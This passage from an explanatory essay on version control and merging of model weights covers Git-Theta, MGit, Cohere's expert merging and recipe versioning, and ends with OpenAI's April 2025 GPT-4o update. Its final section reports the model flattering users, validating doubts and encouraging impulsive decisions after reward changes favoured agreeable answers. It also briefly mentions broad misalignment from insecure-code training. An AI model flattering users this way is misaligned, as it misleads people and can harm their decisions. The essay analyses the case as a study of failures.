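2. It computes a hash of each group and compares it with the hash from the previous version.
3. It stores the groups that changed. For a sparse update it can store only the changed entries and their positions, and for a LoRA update only the two thin tables.
4. It writes a text file with each group's shape, hash and storage location. Git itself tracks only this text file.

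To load an old version, Git-Theta finds the last full copy of each group and applies the later updates to it.

The same calculation can give slightly different last digits on two machines, and even a one-bit difference completely changes an ordinary hash. Git-Theta therefore uses a locality-sensitive hash, which usually gives nearly identical values the same code. If the distance between two versions of a group of weights is below 0.00000001, their hashes match at least 99% of the time. For distances up to 0.000001, the tool also compares the numbers directly.

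Git-Theta can therefore treat a group as unchanged when some of its weights have changed slightly, which Git never does with text. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that such a change could in principle affect the model's predictions, but they call testing for this intractable because in the worst case it would require running the model on every kind of input it might receive. The risk from the hash is small, since a typical weight in the BF16 format has to move thousands of times further than the changes the hash can miss before its stored value changes.

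The diff command lists the parameter groups that were added, removed or modified. *BrainSurgery* (2026) presents a newer tool for editing checkpoints, whose diff also distinguishes changes in shape, number format and values. For an ordinary fine-tune, either tool would list nearly every group in the model, which is similar to giving a programmer a list of changed files without their contents.

Kandpal and colleagues compared Git-Theta with Git LFS on a language model with 3 billion weights:

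| Commit | Size, Git LFS | Size, Git-Theta | Time to add, Git LFS | Time to add, Git-Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 GB | 9.6 GB | 2 min 25 s | 14 min 24 s |
| LoRA training | 11.4 GB | 0.27 GB | 2 min 22 s | 7 min 47 s |
| Full fine-tuning on a new branch | 11.4 GB | 10.62 GB | 2 min 24 s | 13 min 21 s |
| Full fine-tuning on the main branch | 11.4 GB | 10.4 GB | 2 min 23 s | 10 min 35 s |
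| Merge of the two branches | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB | 2 min 23 s | 15 min 51 s |
| Removal of unused vocabulary entries | 11.4 GB | almost 0 | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 41 s |

The paper gives totals of 57.0 GB for Git LFS and 41.5 GB for Git-Theta, a saving of 27%. But the six Git LFS commits add up to 68.4 GB, which would make the saving 39%. Most of the saving comes from the LoRA commit and the vocabulary change, because Git-Theta can store small changes compactly. Full fine-tuning rarely produces small changes. The two full fine-tunes and their merge took only 7–9% less space than with Git LFS, and Kandpal and colleagues attribute that difference to ordinary data compression.

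### Conflicts and merges in Git-Theta

When two branches have changed the same parameter group, Git-Theta reports a conflict and displays a menu. The user can keep the current branch's version of the group, take the other branch's version, return to the common ancestor's version, or average the two branches' versions. Users can also add their own merge methods.

This rule copies Git's textual conflict directly, and it works poorly as a warning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every group, so two fine-tuned branches conflict almost everywhere, whether or not they interfere. Branches trained with reinforcement learning have much the same problem, because their sparse changes still reach nearly every weight table. The rule also misses interference between changes to different groups, as in the two-weight network from the theory of interference.

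Choosing a version for each group separately creates another problem, because weights trained together depend on each other. For example, a network might output $w_1 w_2$, where each weight is its own parameter group and starts at 1. Two branches each train it to output 2. Branch A ends with $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, and branch B ends with $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 4$.

| Choice for $w_1$ | Choice for $w_2$ | Output |
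|---|---|---|
| Branch A | Branch A | 2 |
| Branch A | Branch B | 16 |
| Branch B | Branch A | 0.25 |
| Average | Average | 5.06 |
| Ancestor | Ancestor | 1 |

Both branches output 2, but the merge does so only if the user takes both weights from the same branch. The numbers are extreme, and fine-tunes that stay close to their base would be more compatible. Mixing lines of code from two branches can also break a program, but a programmer can read the lines before choosing.

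In the benchmark, averaging the two branches improved the model's score on one branch's task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The other branch had trained on the same kind of task, so this was an easy merge.

Git-Theta's merge menu has no option for a revert. Suppose a weight was 2.0, a faulty change raised it to 2.3, and later training lowered it to 2.2. Subtracting the faulty change of 0.3 would give 1.9. If Git-Theta handles the revert as Git does, as a merge with the faulty version as the base, its menu offers 2.2, 2.0, 2.3 or 2.1, the average of the first two. Choosing 2.0 for every group restores the old checkpoint and discards the later training. To get 1.9, a user can switch to manual mode, which writes out all three versions of the model, and do the subtraction in another program.

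Git-Theta's documentation advises using the tool with caution. Rebasing doesn't work with special update types, such as low-rank updates. The developers have tested merging only for two branches with a shared ancestor. Gillespie adds that Git-Theta doesn't guarantee that two people who merge the same models separately will get the same result.

### Lineage and ownership

*MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that focuses on how models are related. It keeps a graph with a node for each model and two kinds of links, one for a model made from another and one for a model that replaces another. A model can replace another without being made from it, as when a company replaces its image classifier with one trained from scratch. Each node can also hold tests and the code that makes the model from its parents. If nobody recorded where a model came from, MGit can infer its likely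 origin by comparing structures and weights. It placed 22 of 23 downloaded language models correctly.

MGit has a more cautious rule for merging than Git-Theta:

- If both contributors changed the same layer, it reports a conflict and leaves the merge to a person.
- If they changed different layers that are connected, it reports a possible conflict and calls for tests. Layers count as connected if one eventually feeds the other or both feed a later layer.
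- Otherwise it merges the changes automatically.

Under this rule, the two-weight network would produce a conflict. But the layers of a language model run one after another, so any two of them are connected. The rule allows automatic merging only for parts such as separate output layers for different tasks. Two contributors who fine-tune all the layers always get a conflict.

Hao and colleagues tested other parts of the system on 20 computer-science students, half using MGit and half using a standard programming library. In 15 minutes, the MGit users found an average of 5.3 of the eight faulty models in a collection of 91, and the others found 0.5. The graph made it easy to see that the faulty models shared a structure. In a second task, the students had to update a model after its parent had been trained to handle typing errors. This took an average of 11.3 minutes with MGit and at least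 35.7 without it.

When a parent model changes, MGit updates its child by rerunning the child's creation function on the new parent. In Git, a programmer would instead merge the parent's fix into the existing child. MGit's retraining avoids merging weights, but not every model that Hao and colleagues updated this way became more resistant to errors.

In a system called Medusa, contributors agree before training which parameters each owns. This rules out overlapping changes, but changes to weights with different owners can still interact, as the two-weight network shows.

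Other checks test whether two models can be merged at all. *MergeSE* (2026) describes a tool for merging models that analyse source code. Its inspect command checks whether two checkpoints share a base model, a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and the same type, size and number of layers. A compiler gives programmers similar protection when it rejects mismatched types. Passing these checks is only weak evidence that the models won't interfere with each other, since the mathematics and coding models whose merge collapsed in Lee and colleagues' experiments also shared a base.

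### Adoption of the tools

Few people seem to use Git-Theta. Ecosyste.ms' *git-theta*, an undated page of package statistics, lists 131 downloads in the previous month, 194 GitHub stars, and no new release for a year. Safety CLI's *Git-theta*, a listing with a 2025 copyright date, gives the latest version as 0.2.0, which added support for another checkpoint format. Download counts are a rough measure of use, but popular models have tens of millions of downloads.

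People who build software on published models also change them cautiously. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,988 releases of 323 GitHub projects. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. They tended to add models and keep the old ones. One recorded reason was uncertainty about testing, which led developers to add a second model to check the first. This reason did not appear for libraries. The finding suggests that the difficulty of testing a model makes people reluctant to replace it, but it is only indirect evidence about version control for weights, because these projects use whole models and mostly don't edit them.

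Researchers continue to propose collaborative development. *MedForge* (Tan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) would have hospitals build shared medical models by merging their contributions, since privacy concerns make it hard to pool their data.

### Released models made by merging

Merging is more common inside companies. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, describes in *Command A* (2025) how separate teams trained expert models for subjects such as code, safety and long documents. The company combined them in four stages:

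1. All the experts started from the same instruction-following model.
2. After supervised fine-tuning, Cohere averaged their weights.
3. Teams trained a second set of experts from that average, using examples of better and worse answers, and Cohere averaged those too.
4. Further training, which the report calls polishing, repaired damage from the merges and adapted the model to human preferences.

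Cohere chose each expert's share of the average through manual and automated search. SLERP and task arithmetic were more complicated than averaging and gave no significant improvement. Raising an expert's share usually improved the model on that expert's subject, but the losses on other subjects were much harder to predict.

Cohere looked for clashes between experts, which it calls collisions, by merging all the experts except one and repeating this for different experts. If the score on code rises when the safety expert is left out, the safety expert is damaging the model's coding ability. This method identifies the expert at fault, but it requires a merge and an evaluation for each expert. Merging takes little compute, but Cohere used 500 metrics in developing the model and calls evaluation a significant bottleneck.

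Some collisions came from small differences in style or formatting between the experts' training data. To address this, Cohere gave each expert some training data from the other subjects. It concluded that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each one as good as possible, and the strongest reasoning experts sometimes made the merged model worse. An outside contributor who submits only a finished weight difference would have to train again to meet such conditions.

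Cohere could also undo the addition of a faulty expert by averaging the others again, but only before the second round of training. The second set of experts and the polishing build on the first average, so removing the faulty expert cleanly after those stages would mean repeating them.

Merging two models can give mixed results. The Accio Team's *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model for office work with 35 billion weights, made by averaging the weights of an expert in long tasks and an expert in shorter ones. On WildClawBench, a test of office tasks, the long-task expert scored 50.76, the short-task expert 45.29 and the merged model 48.28. The merged model beat both experts on a test of workflow automation, with 29.0, but did slightly worse than the better expert on a third test. The developers call merging a way of balancing abilities. They then trained the merged model further with reinforcement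 learning, which raised its WildClawBench score to 49.16, still below the long-task expert's. The released model scored 27.6 on the automation test, lower than the merged model had before this training.

Several other developers average models that differ much less:

- *Limite 1B* (2026) reports averaging three runs from one base that used the same data in different orders and with different learning rates. The average beat each run on a mathematics test.
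- The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints of a single training run.
- In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the average of 13 late checkpoints had the best overall rank among the merges tested, but the developers kept an unmerged checkpoint as their main release.

These averages smooth out random variation in training. They don't combine separately developed abilities, so they have little in common with merging two branches of a program.

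Not all developers who train separate experts merge their weights. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports that the makers of DeepSeek-V3.2 trained one model on answers written by specialist models, and that MiMo Flash V2 learned from several specialists' feedback on its own answers. Both methods combine the specialists' behaviour through training, which can adjust all the weights together.

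Companies can therefore merge useful changes if they control every contributor, start all the branches from one checkpoint and can afford to train before and after the merge. Raffel's open community would usually lack control over every contributor and the money for that training.

### Versioning the recipe

Programmers usually keep source code in Git and leave out the compiled program, because anyone can rebuild it from the source. On one view, weights are like the compiled program, and the training data, training code and settings are like the source. Kandpal and colleagues note that researchers often track only the data, code and settings, because checkpoints are so hard to manage.

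Treating the training recipe as source code and the weights as its compiled output would restore several properties that weights lack. A reviewer can read a diff that adds 500 medical questions and answers. If two people change the learning rate, Git reports a textual conflict. To revert the medical change, a team deletes those questions and trains again, keeping later additions to the recipe. It is also unsurprising on this view that nobody can interpret a change of −0.4 in one weight, since programmers don't review compiled files number by number either.

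Being able to read a training recipe doesn't make its effects predictable. A reviewer would have found no sign in Betley and colleagues' insecure-code examples of the broad misalignment that followed, and in Rao and colleagues' experiments even the length of the answers mattered. Reading source code is informative because the programming language defines what each line does, but no comparable rules define what a training example does.

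The more obvious objection is cost. Compiling a program often takes minutes, while training a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars. A team can spend less by storing the base checkpoint and versioning only the recipe for later stages, as MGit's creation functions allow, but it must still repeat every stage after the one it undoes.

Retraining may also produce a noticeably different model from the same recipe. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that two training runs of a small decision model that differed only in random seed disagreed on 9.5% of test decisions. If a team removes a dataset, retrains such a model and finds that 10% of its decisions have changed, it can attribute almost none of that change to the dataset. It would need several runs with the data and several without to separate the dataset's effect from chance. An exact replay like Abdullah X's would avoid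 this problem, but only if the team had logged the first run for that purpose.

Two changes to a recipe can also clash without any conflict in the text. If one person adds a data source and another adds a new reward signal in a separate file, Git will merge the two changes without a warning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combined changes to the training recipe in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them in one updated model and evaluates the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI started releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day.

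The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

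A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose training compares an honest answer with a flattering one, and two changes to the rewards each shift the comparison by 0.6 towards flattery:

| Rewards in use | Honest answer's advantage |
|---|---|
| Main signal | +1.0 |
| Main signal and change A | +0.4 |
| Main signal and change B | +0.4 |
| Main signal and both changes | −0.2 |

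Training still favours honesty with either change alone, so testing each change separately would reveal little wrong. The effects simply add up, as they did with the shop's double packaging fee, so training with both changes favours flattery.

It is uncertain whether GPT-4o's changes combined in this way. Testing this would have required training versions with different combinations of the changes and measuring the sycophancy of each, and OpenAI reported no such experiment in its account. It wrote that account of its own mistake within days of the rollback, and outsiders can't check the explanation. Because OpenAI combined the changes in training rather than by adding weight differences, the case is no evidence for or against any merge operator. It is a real example of changes that passed separate tests but went wrong when released together, and a reason not to expect a versioned recipe to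 prevent semantic conflicts.

The tests of the combined model also missed the problem. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It then began adding sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good. The new tests will help with this kind of failure, but the next one may be something nobody has thought to measure.

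Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before a conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing any weights. On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The full rollback was a restore, so it withdrew the entire model update, including any improvements from the fresher data. A revert would have removed only the changes that caused the sycophancy, but OpenAI had not established which ones those were. Even if it had known, it would probably have had to train and test a new model without them while users kept talking to the sycophantic one.
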